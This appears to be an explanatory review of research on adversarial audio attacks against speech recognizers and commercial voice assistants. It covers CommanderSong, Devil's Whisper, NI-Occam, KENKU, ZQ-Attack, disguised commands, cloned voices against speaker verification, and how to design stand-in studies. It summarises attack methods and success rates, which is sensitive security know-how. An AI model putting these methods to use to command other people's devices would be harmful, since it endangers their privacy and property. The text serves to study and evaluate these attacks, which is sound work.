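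Companies rarely disclose enough about their speech recognizers for researchers to choose a similar open model. Abdullah and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nothing was publicly known about the internals of Facebook's Wit or the Azure service they tested. Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral are exceptions because their developers publish the models and sell access to them.

There is little public evidence about how the main voice assistants are related to open models. The best-known clue about Alexa is that an Echo showed signs of Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. But in the experiments on pretraining and fine-tuning, the attacks exploited what the models had learned from data, and systems can share a toolkit without sharing that learning.

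Outsiders can look for indirect signs that a product is built on a public model. A product that transcribes noise as a credit for volunteer subtitlers may descend from Whisper, although another model trained on similar subtitles could do the same. If attack audio prepared on one family of public models repeatedly worked on a product, and equally strong audio from other families didn't, common ancestry would be a reasonable guess. It wouldn't be proof, since attacks on faint sounds can carry over between recognizers with no known relationship.

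## How have attacks prepared on open recognizers fared against commercial systems?

Most researchers who attack a commercial product have to choose an open model without knowing how closely it resembles the target, yet reported results have improved a great deal. In 2018, hidden commands prepared on Kaldi also worked on one smartphone app. By 2024, researchers reported success with every command they tried on Siri and Alexa. The attacks got better, but some teams also used the product itself to help, and the later studies counted successes more generously.

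### Kaldi, with and without help

The CommanderSong attack of 2018 alters songs so that Kaldi transcribes them as commands. Chen, Yuan and colleagues report in *Devil's Whisper* (2020) that its audio also worked over the air on a phone app from the speech company iFlytek. When they tried the same method on Google's cloud transcription service, they got only fragments, such as "Hey Google" and "phone". They later tested CommanderSong clips of eight commands, two each on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and an Amazon Echo. They played each command ten times, and none of the 80 plays worked.

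Chen and colleagues then changed the method to help the audio transfer to commercial systems. They tested it with ten commands on each of those four products and on an IBM transcription service. For the IBM service, they played the audio in a room and submitted recordings of it. The attack worked for 13 of the 50 commands (26%) when prepared on Kaldi alone, and for 49 (98%) in its full version.

The full version of the attack also relied on the vendors' transcription services. For each target, the researchers sent about 1,500 recordings of synthesized speech to the vendor's service, kept those it recognized, and used them to train a small local recognizer. They prepared the attack audio on Kaldi and this local model in turn, checking it against the service as they went. The 98% therefore reflects what an attacker can do with an open model and access to the vendor's service, and the 26% is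 a better guide to how well attacks prepared on Kaldi alone work on commercial systems. Even the 26% may be somewhat high, because Chen and colleagues describe testing clips on the vendor's service before choosing which to play to the devices, except in Amazon's case.

A smaller test suggests that information from the target service mattered more than having a second model. When Chen and colleagues paired Kaldi with another open model that had not been trained on any such information, only one of four commands worked on Google Assistant and none worked on Google Home.

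An attack's success on a company's transcription service did not reliably predict its success on the company's voice assistant. Google offered several transcription models, and audio prepared on Kaldi alone worked for all ten commands on the phone-call model, none on the model for voice commands and searches, and four on Google Assistant. The full attack worked for four of ten commands on Amazon's transcription service and all ten on the Echo. Chen and colleagues found that Amazon's service also failed to recognize some of the plain synthesized commands, while the Echo always recognized them. They suggest that Amazon used different models for the two, or set the Echo to accept commands more readily.

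### Preparing the audio without the product

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, describe NI-Occam, an attack that does not query the target system. It uses only Kaldi and tries to recreate the main features of a spoken command inside a song. They played the audio about 15 centimetres from five assistants and allowed three attempts. They tested ten commands on each assistant, and the attack worked for 26 of the 50 (52%), with six successes each on Siri, Cortana and iFlytek and four each on Google Assistant and the Echo.

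This is twice the rate that Chen and colleagues got from Kaldi alone, but the tests differ too much to attribute the whole gain to the new method. Chen and colleagues' commands began with a wake phrase such as "Okay Google", so the audio also had to wake the device, while NI-Occam's commands had no wake word. But Chen and colleagues played each clip up to 30 times, and Zheng and colleagues found that their own success rate rose to 70% with 17 or more plays.

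Success also depended on the command. "Call my wife", "play music" and "turn off the light" worked on all five assistants and account for 15 of the 26 successes, while "take a picture" and "make it warmer" worked on none. In a larger test of 60 commands, 43 worked on Cortana and 35 on Siri.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used no surrogate recognizer in *KENKU*. They adjusted a song until its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, the hand-designed features that many recognizers compute first, resembled those of a synthesized command. One setting balances success against quietness, and they tuned it for each target by sending test clips. The attack worked for all ten commands on cloud services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. They also tested Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, which they started by pressing a button, a shortcut they say they took from earlier studies.

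The strongest reported result for an attack that never queries its target comes from *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, which presents ZQ-Attack. Its stand-ins were four small open recognizers published by Nvidia, two built on convolutional networks and two on Transformers. The attack mixes a synthesized command quietly into a song, then adjusts the mixture using all four recognizers. All ten commands worked on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, and on Siri and an Echo Dot with the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away. Another 20 commands all worked on the four services.

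The table sets these results side by side. The first Devil's Whisper row covers the version prepared on Kaldi alone.

| Attack | Open model | Contact with the vendor's systems during preparation | Commercial targets | What counts as success | Commands that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong clips, played by Chen and colleagues | Kaldi | None | Four assistants | The device obeys | 0 of 8 |
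| Devil's Whisper, Kaldi alone | Kaldi | Possibly some, to choose clips | Four assistants, one service over the air | Works at least twice in 30 plays | 13 of 50 |
| Devil's Whisper, full attack | Kaldi and a local model | About 1,500 queries per target, plus checks | Same | Same | 49 of 50 |
| NI-Occam | Kaldi | None | Five assistants | Works within three plays | 26 of 50 |
| KENKU | None | Queries to tune one setting | Five services | At least one clip gives the exact text | 50 of 50 |
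| ZQ-Attack, files | Four Nvidia models | None | Four services | At least one clip gives the exact text | 40 of 40 |
| ZQ-Attack, over the air | Same | None | Siri and Alexa | At least one of ten clips works within three plays | 20 of 20 |

Only the attacks without contact test how well an open model predicts a product's behaviour. They show a large improvement between 2018 and 2024, from no successes on the four assistants to complete success on two. (AudioHijack's results from 2026 belong to an easier case, because the researchers could download versions of the models that the services ran.)

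Even with one surrogate, ZQ-Attack worked for 81% of commands on average, and this rose to 99% with two and 100% with four. Using four surrogates instead of one also made the audio less noisy. The signal-to-noise ratio was 5.35 decibels higher, so the disturbance had less than a third of the energy.

### One working clip is enough

The last column of the table counts commands, and a command can succeed even if most of its clips fail. Suppose each clip works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* clips works is

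1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each clip for a command independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An attack can therefore have a high success rate per command even though most of its clips fail.

ZQ-Attack's device test used ten clips per command, and an average of 6.6 of them worked. With *p* = 0.66, the formula gives a success rate above 99.99% per command, so a perfect score is expected even if each clip works only about two times in three.

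The perfect score means that every command in this set succeeded at least once. The average of 6.6 does not establish this, because it could come from a few commands that always fail and others that always work. Clips for the same command are not fully independent, since they share a target sentence and may share a song.

An attacker in someone's kitchen would care more about the chance that a single play works, and this is lower again. The researchers played each clip up to three times. If all clips are equally good and the plays are independent, the chance *q* that one play works satisfies

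1 − (1 − *q*)³ = 0.66

which gives *q* ≈ 0.30. If each clip instead either always works or never does, the chance is 66%. A randomly chosen clip played once would therefore work somewhere between 30% and 66% of the time. The same reasoning puts NI-Occam between 22% and 52%, if each command had only one clip. But the noise levels that Zheng and colleagues list for the same command differ between assistants, which suggests that they sometimes used different clips.

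Chen and colleagues report how often each clip worked in 30 plays. They counted a command as successful if its clip worked at least twice. This threshold is lenient, since a clip that works only 10% of the time would pass it about 82% of the time. Across the 49 successful commands, 787 of 1,470 plays worked, or about 54%. Individual clips ranged from 2 of 30 plays on the IBM service to all 30 on the Echo.

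ZQ-Attack's results on open recognizers show how much the two measures can differ. The researchers saved each version of the audio that all four surrogates transcribed correctly, then tried these clips on 16 other recognizers. Every command worked on every recognizer, for a score of 100%, but on average 65% of the clips worked. On the medium-sized version of Citrinet, just 2.6% of the clips for "send a text" worked, which still counted as a full success. An attacker who chose ten of those clips at random would have had only about a 23% chance of finding one that worked.

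### Hidden speech or a trick?

NI-Occam, KENKU and ZQ-Attack all put something of the spoken command into the audio, which may explain their success better than the choice of surrogate. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which never transferred between identically trained copies of DeepSpeech, needs only a disturbance that changes the transcript, whether or not it resembles speech. A product may act on clips from the three later attacks because it recognizes a faint command through the music, as Microsoft's recognizer may have done with the song clips in the 2021 survey.

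Two of the teams tried the control that the survey lacked, a plain mixture of song and synthesized speech. Chen and colleagues made mixtures for eight commands at two volumes and played each mixture ten times.

| Audio | Plays that worked, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | 46 |
| Plain mixture at about the same signal-to-noise ratio | 9 |
| Plain mixture with the speech made relatively louder | 42 |

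All nine successes in the second row came from one command, "take a picture". The louder mixtures worked about as often as the attack, but on first hearing, an average of 43% of listeners could make out more than half of the command in them, and nobody could with the attack audio. So the attack did more than hide a voice under a song, although the version in this comparison had used information from the vendors' services.

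Zheng and colleagues ran the same control for NI-Occam, an attack prepared without contact with the target system. Plain mixtures of speech and song worked for 10 of 50 commands (20%), compared with 26 for NI-Occam, even though the speech in the mixtures was stronger relative to the song. Listeners recognized more than 80% of the mixtures on first hearing, compared with 4% to 12% of the NI-Occam clips. On Siri, however, the plain mixtures worked for five commands and NI-Occam for six, so most of NI-Occam's success there could be ordinary speech recognition, and its advantage was that people found it harder to understand.

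The ZQ-Attack paper compares the attack with earlier ones but not with the plain mixture it starts from, so it is unclear how much the later adjustments contributed to transfer. In its listening tests, people recognized about 4% of the commands over a laptop's speakers after a second hearing. Over noise-cancelling headphones, they recognized 23% and reported background speech in 46% of cases. Many clips evidently contain audible traces of a voice, which makes success on a product less surprising. The attack could still do harm, since people don't usually wear headphones to check what a nearby speaker is playing.

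### Are accurate recognizers easier to attack?

If the audio contains faint speech, a better recognizer should be more likely to pick it up. The ZQ-Attack paper offers some evidence for this. It compares each open recognizer's word error rate on difficult LibriSpeech recordings with the share of clips that fooled it. Recognizers with fewer errors tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of −0.93 among seven versions of Whisper and −0.76 among the other 13 recognizers. The paper calls the link "potential" and suggests that stronger recognizers extract subtle features better.

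The evidence is weaker than these two numbers suggest. Correlations of this kind are sensitive to outliers, such as a very small model that makes many errors. When the researchers compared only the recognizers' order, the correlation weakened to −0.61 for Whisper and −0.58 for the rest. With seven models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation at least as strong as −0.61 about 15% of the time.

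The model's family also hinders attacks. The table lists the 12 recognizers outside the Whisper family for which the researchers give detailed results. Citrinet, ContextNet and both types of Conformer are larger versions of the four surrogates.

| Recognizer | Word error rate | Clips that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Jasper | 12.0% | 25% |
| QuartzNet | 10.4% | 22% |
| Citrinet, medium | 8.9% | 16% |
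| Citrinet, large | 7.9% | 38% |
| ContextNet, medium | 5.0% | 50% |
| ContextNet, large | 3.9% | 56% |
| Conformer-CTC, medium | 5.9% | 98% |
| Conformer-CTC, large | 4.5% | 92% |
| Conformer-CTC, extra large | 3.7% | 90% |
| Conformer-Transducer, medium | 4.7% | 99% |
| Conformer-Transducer, large | 3.7% | 69% |
| Conformer-Transducer, extra large | 3.0% | 63% |

Across the whole table, the more accurate recognizers are generally easier to fool. Within the two Conformer families, however, the more accurate versions are harder to fool, perhaps because they are larger and have less in common with the small surrogates. Much of the overall correlation comes from the Conformers, which are both accurate and easy to attack, and two of the four surrogates were Conformers.

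But a close relationship to a surrogate doesn't fully explain the results either. Citrinet's medium version was the most resistant to the attack, even though it is a direct relative of one surrogate. Whisper was not among the surrogates, yet about 82% of clips worked on average across four of its sizes. The attack may rely on faint speech that Whisper recognizes better than Citrinet does, which would explain both results.

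Researchers often pick an older recognizer as a stand-in because it is well documented and easy to attack directly. If attacks of this type transfer better to accurate recognizers, a failed transfer to an old model would be weak evidence that the attack will fail on a modern product, which could be the easier target. The results on commercial services are consistent with that pattern but can't confirm it, because the vendors mostly don't disclose their models or error rates, and the researchers report success on the services only by command.

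### Failures that go unreported

Published success rates are probably higher than the rate among all attempts, because a team whose audio fails on every product has little to publish. Most of the known failures, including CommanderSong's 80 failed plays, come from papers that present a better attack and test older ones for comparison. These comparisons are also biased, since the team benefits if the older attack does badly and may not set it up as carefully as its inventors would. Later teams that re-ran Devil's Whisper, NI-Occam and KENKU all got lower success rates than the original papers report, but it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the setup and how much from changes in the products.

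Researchers also make choices within a study that favour success. Chen and colleagues began with ten songs and kept the five that hid the commands best. One Google Assistant clip failed on the phone they used for the others, so they tried another phone and loudspeaker, and it worked. They disclose both choices, and neither is unreasonable if the goal is to show that an attack is possible. But the resulting 98% doesn't measure how often the attack would work with an arbitrary song, command and phone.

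Their test of popular music gives a better idea of how often the attack works. They took the same three seconds from each song in the Billboard Top 100 for a week in November 2018 and tried to hide two commands for Microsoft's transcription service and two for Google's. Depending on the command, they succeeded with 56 to 60 of the 100 songs. The rest failed even though the attack could query the service and the audio didn't have to travel across a room.

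The choice of commands is narrower still. Wu and colleagues took their ten commands from Zheng and colleagues to compare the attacks fairly, and ZQ-Attack's main test uses practically the same ten. All are short household requests, such as "open the door" and "send a text", and Chen and colleagues observed that assistants recognize common requests like these especially well. Longer and less familiar commands have been tested less, with mixed results. ZQ-Attack's 20 further commands, including "I have a secret to tell you", all worked, but the researchers tried them only as files. The full version of Devil's Whisper got IBM's service to transcribe ten everyday sentences, but the longest, at 11 words, worked only 2 times out of 30 when the researchers played it in a room.

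## What did later re-tests on real devices find?

For their 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues re-ran published attacks against the cloud transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and against five assistants: Google Home, an Amazon Echo, Siri, Bixby and Cortana. Unlike most teams that re-run old attacks, they had no new attack of their own to present. Several attacks that nearly always worked on the cloud services hardly ever worked on the devices. These results are for the products as they were in 2023.

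### Commands disguised as noise

Two of the attacks turn a spoken command into something people should take for noise. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) reduced a command to the features recognizers typically use, then reconstructed a sound from those features alone. This loses much of the detail people rely on. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distorted commands in ways that leave such features nearly unchanged, such as by reversing very short stretches of sound (time inversion) or speeding up the recording (time scaling).

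Neither attack needs a surrogate, so the stand-in here is the vendor's own cloud service. Wang and colleagues sent ten clips per method to the cloud services as files, then played them to the devices from a loudspeaker 50 centimetres away at about 75 dBA.

| Method | Google cloud | Google Home | Amazon cloud | Echo | Microsoft cloud | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from features | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
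| Random phase shifts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time inversion | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Time scaling | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Inversion and scaling together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total, out of 50 | 23 | 4 | 22 | 6 | 33 | 5 |

None of the 50 clips worked on Siri or Bixby.

Google's cloud service accepted 46% of the clips and Google Home accepted 8%. Amazon's cloud service accepted 44% and the Echo 12%. The cloud results predicted the ranking of the methods better than the acceptance rates. Time inversion was the best method, or tied for best, on all three devices in the table, and was at or near the top on the cloud services. Every method that failed completely on a vendor's cloud service also failed on its device. Smaller differences between methods mean little with ten clips. The cloud results did not predict the ranking of the vendors. Microsoft's cloud service was by far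 the easiest to fool, but Cortana was about as hard to fool as Google Home and the Echo.

### The room or the product?

The cloud services received clean audio files, while the devices received sound that had crossed a room. A clip could fail on Google Home because the loudspeaker or the room blurred it, the device never woke up, its noise removal discarded part of the sound, or Google uses a different recognizer there. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they woke the devices for this test, which matters because the recognizers failed on every disguised wake phrase, such as "OK Google". They also give no results for ordinary commands played at the same volume.

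Carlini and colleagues had included that control in 2016, when they played ordinary and disguised commands over background noise to two phones about three metres away that used Google's recognizer. The phones recognized 85% of the ordinary commands (102 of 120 plays) and 60% of the disguised ones (72 of 120), so the conditions in the room probably caused some of the attack's failures. The disguised "OK Google" worked 38 times out of 40, and the ordinary version worked 36 times. Google's updates may explain why nothing similar worked in 2023, but Carlini and colleagues had also tuned their clips by hand against the recognizer and played them louder, at 88 decibels. One of their three disguised commands, "call 911", was barely hidden, since listeners understood it 94% of the time.

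For untargeted attacks, the control is to play and re-record unaltered speech. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, these recordings had a word error rate of 7%, compared with 78% for the attack audio, so the room and equipment account for few of the errors.

Abdullah and colleagues tested whether their clips still worked after being played aloud. They recorded the clips from a foot (30 centimetres) away and sent the recordings to five commercial services, which correctly transcribed 16 of 20, including all four sent to Google's. Playing and recording the clips evidently did little harm, even though the researchers had picked the most distorted ones that each service still accepted as files. But they left out wake phrases and didn't test an assistant.

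Wang and colleagues' time-inverted clips should have been easier to recognize than Abdullah and colleagues', because reversing longer stretches of audio distorts speech less. Wang's team reversed stretches of 5 milliseconds, while Abdullah's went down to about 1.5 milliseconds for Google. Google Home still accepted only two of Wang's ten clips. This suggests that the device causes much of the gap between the two studies' results, although Wang's loudspeaker was farther away and Google had had four years to change its recognizer.

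In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested all three steps with the same attack. They distorted commands inside a speech synthesizer and queried each vendor's cloud service to find versions the service still understood. The table shows their results averaged over 14 settings of the attack.

| How the system received the audio | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| As a file, cloud service | 85% | 57% |
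| As a recording of the loudspeaker, cloud service | 67% | 48% |
| Through the air, assistant (Echo or Cortana) | 51% | 45% |

The Echo's score covers ten commands, while the other scores also include two sentences that the Echo doesn't respond to. This doesn't explain the Echo's lower score, because even if recordings of those two sentences made in the room had fooled Amazon's cloud service in every setting, recordings of the other ten would still have succeeded about 61% of the time. The Echo was therefore harder to fool than the cloud service, even though Cheng and colleagues allowed ten plays on an assistant and only three recordings for a cloud service. Cortana's score was close to that of Microsoft's cloud service, though the extra plays may hide a difference.

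Room conditions may also have reduced the success rate more in Wang's test than in that of Cheng and colleagues, who prepared their audio to withstand added noise and played it from 15 centimetres. In a smaller test with seven clips, moving the loudspeaker from 15 to 50 centimetres reduced the number of successful clips from six to three on the Echo and from seven to six on Cortana.

To separate the causes fully, a researcher would test the same clips in four ways: as files, as recordings sent to the cloud service, on the device after a person says the wake word normally, and on the device with a disguised wake word. The drops in success from one test to the next would show the effects of the room, the product and the wake word, in that order. Playing ordinary commands at the same volume would show how much of each drop is unrelated to the attack.

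### Altered songs and altered speech

Wang and colleagues also re-ran four attacks that use adversarial audio, again with ten clips each.

| Attack | Google cloud | Google Home | Amazon cloud | Echo | Microsoft cloud | Cortana | Siri | Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robust" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpecPatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
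| SMACK | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first two attacks, which target DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech2, are the only ones in this group that rely on an open recognizer alone. They failed in all 160 tests. The room can't be the main reason they failed, because the audio files failed too.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, Devil's Whisper worked every time on two cloud services but never on a device. The original paper had reported success with nearly every command on three of the same assistants: Google Home, the Echo and Cortana. Wang and colleagues may not have tested quite the same attack, because they prepared their clips by estimating gradients from queries, whereas the original method alternated between Kaldi and a small local model. For Siri and Bixby, which have no public interface to query, they reused clips made for other targets.

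To find the cause, Wang and colleagues mixed a plain spoken command into the same music at the same power and played it in the room. The recognizers picked up the command in every mixture, so the music wasn't drowning it out. Wang and colleagues suspect that the devices' processing removes the attack's disturbance before recognition. The loudspeaker and the air could also have damaged the disturbance, and sending a recording of the attack clips to Google's cloud service would have helped to tell which explanation is right.

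SMACK changes the rhythm and intonation of clear speech and adds no noise. It lost only half of its successes when moved from Google's cloud service to Google Home, and some clips prepared for Google also worked on Siri. Its weaknesses are that people can hear the speech and that the false transcript has to sound like the real words. In one example, a recognizer transcribed "typhoon is coming" as "an iPhone is coming".

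Results on Google's cloud service did not predict how well these attacks would work on Google Home, or how they would rank. Anyone choosing an attack by those results would have picked Devil's Whisper (ten against eight), which failed on the device.

### Cloned voices

Wang and colleagues' test of speaker verification avoids part of the problem because they played all the cloned voices over the air, both to the open verifier and to the phones. They cloned ten volunteers' voices with two research models and two commercial services. The verifier was SpeechBrain's ECAPA-TDNN model, with a similarity threshold of 0.25.

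Every cloning method got past SpeechBrain, but none of the clones from the research models or the services' "instant" mode woke Siri or Bixby. The services' high-quality mode, which learns from many more recordings of the victim, produced clones that scored above 0.5 on SpeechBrain, more than double its threshold. Even so, at least half of the samples from the best method failed on the phones.

SpeechBrain's verifier works with any words, while Siri and Bixby check the voice on a fixed wake phrase. Wang and colleagues suggest that the phones also learn how the owner says that phrase. Recordings of the enrolled wake phrases, played from a loudspeaker, woke the assistants when there was little noise, so playback was not the obstacle.

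The same recordings help explain another failure. Adversarial audio prepared on two older types of speaker model fooled those models every time when supplied as a file, but failed in all 80 tests when played over the air to SpeechBrain, Google, Siri and Bixby. The researchers had made the disturbance about as strong as the speech, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels. When they played the genuine wake phrases with weaker white noise, at a ratio of 5 decibels, Google Assistant woke 70% of the time, Siri 20% and Bixby never, so at least on Bixby the attack would probably have failed even if the voice had matched perfectly.

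Alexa's voice checks are less strict. According to Wang and colleagues, anyone can wake it, and it checks the voice only for some private operations, such as email and purchases. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), synthesized commands succeeded on Alexa 62% of the time on average, and all 14 participants had at least two accepted. Even another person's voice sometimes gave access to data that voice profiles were supposed to protect.

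*Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* tested Alexa's voice matching with commands spliced together from fragments of a person's recorded speech. Alexa understood 169 of 180 commands. For 19 of the 20 voice profiles, it reported the highest of four levels of confidence that the speaker was the enrolled user. When the voice was not the enrolled user's, Alexa still reported one of the two highest levels for 53 of 180 pairs of speakers.

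The researchers sent the audio to Amazon's developer console inside a computer, without a physical device, loudspeaker or microphone. To avoid handling people's biometric data, they enrolled each user with a synthetic voice, so the results may not hold for someone who enrolled in person. Still, the results suggest that a verifier as lenient as SpeechBrain's could be a reasonable stand-in for Alexa's check, though it is a poor one for Siri's.

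### Re-tests from 2025

*MetaGuardian* (2025) seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who had no success with Devil's Whisper on Siri, Google Home or the Echo. The paper describes a protective 3D-printed microphone cover, which the researchers tested against attacks they had reproduced. It lists Devil's Whisper as compatible with an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro, a fifth-generation Echo Dot and a HomePod mini.

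Both results could be right. A list of compatible devices shows that an attack can work, but not how often. Researchers testing a defence need a working attack to block, so they have good reason to keep trying where Wang and colleagues would have recorded a failure. The same list includes only one phone for the older CommanderSong attack, an iPhone 14 Pro running iFlytek's assistant. That matches the attack's early success on iFlytek and its later failure on other assistants.

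*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) compares untargeted methods, which are meant to keep eavesdroppers from transcribing private speech. The researchers prepared the audio on DeepSpeech2. An older method by Zong and colleagues came second on both Google's and Amazon's cloud services, with success rates of 63% and 50%, but last on the assistants, with six successes in 30 tests on Google Assistant and none on Alexa. AdvDDoS came last on both cloud services, at 31% and 19%, but second on both assistants, with 18 and 11 successes.

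The scoring explains at least some of this reversal. The researchers excluded a clip if a cloud service returned nothing for it, but counted it as a failure if an assistant did the same. Alexa gave no output for any of Zong's clips, which were very noisy. For someone who wants to keep speech private, no output would arguably be a success.

The researchers' own method, AudioShield, worked in 28 of 30 tests on Siri, which had been one of the two most resistant assistants in Wang's re-tests. AudioShield only had to make Siri get at least half of the characters wrong, which can be easy even on a device that is hard to command with distorted sound. The researchers also kept the best of three plays.

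### How product updates make results expire

When a vendor updates its recognizer, attack audio that depends on fine details of the old model may stop working. Cheng and colleagues measured this on four cloud services. They collected 50 to 100 working clips for each service on 1 October 2022 and retested them in January 2023.

| Service | Clips that still worked after three months |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% |
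| Tencent | 94% |
| Microsoft | 92% |
| iFlytek | 74% |

They repeated the test three more times over the next 15 days and got exactly the same percentages. Random variation in the services' answers therefore probably didn't cause the earlier losses, and iFlytek probably changed its model between October and January. If clips kept failing on iFlytek at that rate, about 30% would still work after a year (0.74⁴). Services don't update their models at a steady rate, so the true figure could be far from that.

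Cheng and colleagues argue that their clips keep working longer than ordinary adversarial audio, which they say is too close to the point where a model's output changes. Their test included no ordinary adversarial audio for comparison, so it can't confirm this.

An update that breaks old clips may not stop the method that produced them, because an attacker can use it to make new ones. Cheng and colleagues followed individual clips, while Wang and colleagues tested whether published methods still worked. Feature reconstruction still fooled Google's cloud service nine times out of ten, seven years after Carlini and colleagues described it.

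## How should a stand-in study be designed and reported?

Wang and colleagues' re-tests would be easier to interpret if the team had also reported how often the devices obeyed ordinary commands in the same room. A study should choose its measurements according to what it sets out to claim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) start their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, from the same point. A study of how to keep attackers from fooling one particular spam filter, they explain, needs very different tests from a study of the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system.

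### Start with the claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a stand-in alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of model has a weakness | Working attacks on several models of that kind, and tests on other kinds | Yes |
| One attack or defence beats another | Both tested on the same clips and recognizers, with equal effort spent on each | Yes, for the recognizers tested |
| A named product is at risk | Tests on that product, with version and date | No |

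The first claim is worth making even if no product is involved. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion tests, whereas an attacker who searches for that failure may find it. For the third claim, a stand-in can give a reason to test the product but can't replace that test.

In *Position*, an essay on attacks against language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state whether they are studying real-world security or trying to advance scientific understanding. They want readers to judge each paper by its stated purpose. Stand-in studies often blur the two purposes by introducing the problem with smart speakers that unlock doors, then running experiments on a recognizer that transcribes audio files.

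Every stand-in study needs a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim either can't be tested or could be contradicted by almost any experiment. For a voice assistant, the threat model should state how loud and how far away the loudspeaker is, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker also has to wake the device.

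### Choose several recognizers and hold some back

Which of two recognizers is more robust can depend on the attack. Olivier and Raj found that Transformers were harder to attack than recurrent models when projected gradient descent was used to cause any error, but easier to attack with Carlini and Wagner's targeted method. The targeted method worked on every clip for two Transformers, with the disturbance 37 to 40 decibels weaker than the speech. On one recurrent model, it worked on 66% of clips, with a much louder disturbance only 14 decibels weaker than the speech. Testing with only one of these attacks would have led to the wrong general conclusion about which design is safer. Olivier and Raj therefore recommend testing new attacks on several models and new models with several attacks.

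The quality of the recordings matters too. When Olivier and Raj tried the attack that removes faint sounds, it had little effect until the distortion was easy to hear. They suspect that the attack worked better in the original study partly because that study used lower-quality recordings.

Researchers should decide in advance which recognizers they will use to prepare the audio and which they will hold back for the final test. The held-back group should include a close relative of one of those used to prepare the audio and at least one recognizer unrelated to any of them, because attacks often carry over between related recognizers. If the researchers adjust the attack after seeing results on a held-back recognizer, they need a new recognizer for the final test.

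Researchers who train a recognizer or a defence themselves should repeat the training several times and report every run, because copies trained with the same settings can respond differently to an attack. Researchers usually can't retrain a large public model, so they have to use several published ones.

Carlini and colleagues also urge researchers to release their code and the exact trained model they tested. They mention an earlier project in which rebuilding other people's defences took five times as long as testing them. The exact model matters even more in speech research, because a targeted clip may work only with the original parameters.

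### Add controls and record every stage

The most useful control is an ordinary command played at the same volume and from the same place as the attack clip. If an assistant obeys 9 of 10 ordinary commands but only 2 of 10 attack clips, the room and equipment probably explain little of the attack's failure. If it obeys only 3 of the ordinary commands, the test provides little evidence about the attack.

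An untargeted attack also needs a control that uses random noise as strong as the attack's disturbance. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random disturbances per example, which is practical only with audio files. For a targeted attack, the plain mixture of voice and music is a better control, because random noise will almost never produce a chosen sentence.

An attack can also fail because the researchers ran it badly, and Carlini and colleagues list some simple checks for this. The success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed a larger disturbance, and reach 100% when there is no limit, since the attacker could then replace the recording with the command itself. If doubling the number of rounds changes the result, the attack had not finished. These checks are easy to run on a stand-in but nearly impossible to run on a product.

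Researchers should test each clip as a file, as a recording made in the room, and over the air against the whole assistant. If they give every clip an identifier and log where it fails, readers can see whether the clips that woke the device were also the ones it transcribed correctly. Researchers could also organize their results by the stages that Chen and colleagues used to sort attacks in their 2021 survey.

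The report should give the success rate per play as well as per command, and the number of commands, clips and plays used to calculate them. It should also give the version and settings of each open model, and the test date and software version for each product. Rando and colleagues warn that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell which version they tested. Test dates let a later team see that two conflicting results are a year apart, even if they can't identify the versions.

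### Measure how well the stand-in predicts the product

To find out how well a stand-in predicts a product's vulnerability, researchers can run the same set of attacks on both. They then need to compare both how the attacks rank and how often they succeed, because a stand-in can predict one correctly without predicting the other.

Rank correlation measures agreement in order. Rank the *n* attacks from most to least successful on each system, and let *d* be the difference between an attack's two ranks. If there are no ties, the rank correlation is

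*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the attacks' success rates fall in the same order on the stand-in and the product, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Calibration compares the success rates themselves. If a stand-in is well calibrated, attacks that work on it 70% of the time, for example, also work about 70% of the time on the product.

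In this invented example, researchers try 50 clips of each of five attacks.

| Attack | Worked on the stand-in | Worked on the product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (90%) | 12 (24%) |
| B | 35 (70%) | 8 (16%) |
| C | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) |
| D | 20 (40%) | 3 (6%) |
| E | 10 (20%) | 1 (2%) |

Every *d* is zero, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But the average success rate is 56% on the stand-in and 11.6% on the product. A vendor could use the stand-in to decide which attack to deal with first, but not to estimate how often an attack would succeed on customers' devices.

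Dividing every stand-in result by the same number wouldn't fix the calibration, because attack A keeps about a quarter of its success on the product and attack E only a tenth. The researchers could fit a curve to the five points, but they would have to check it on other attacks, and again after the vendor updates the product.

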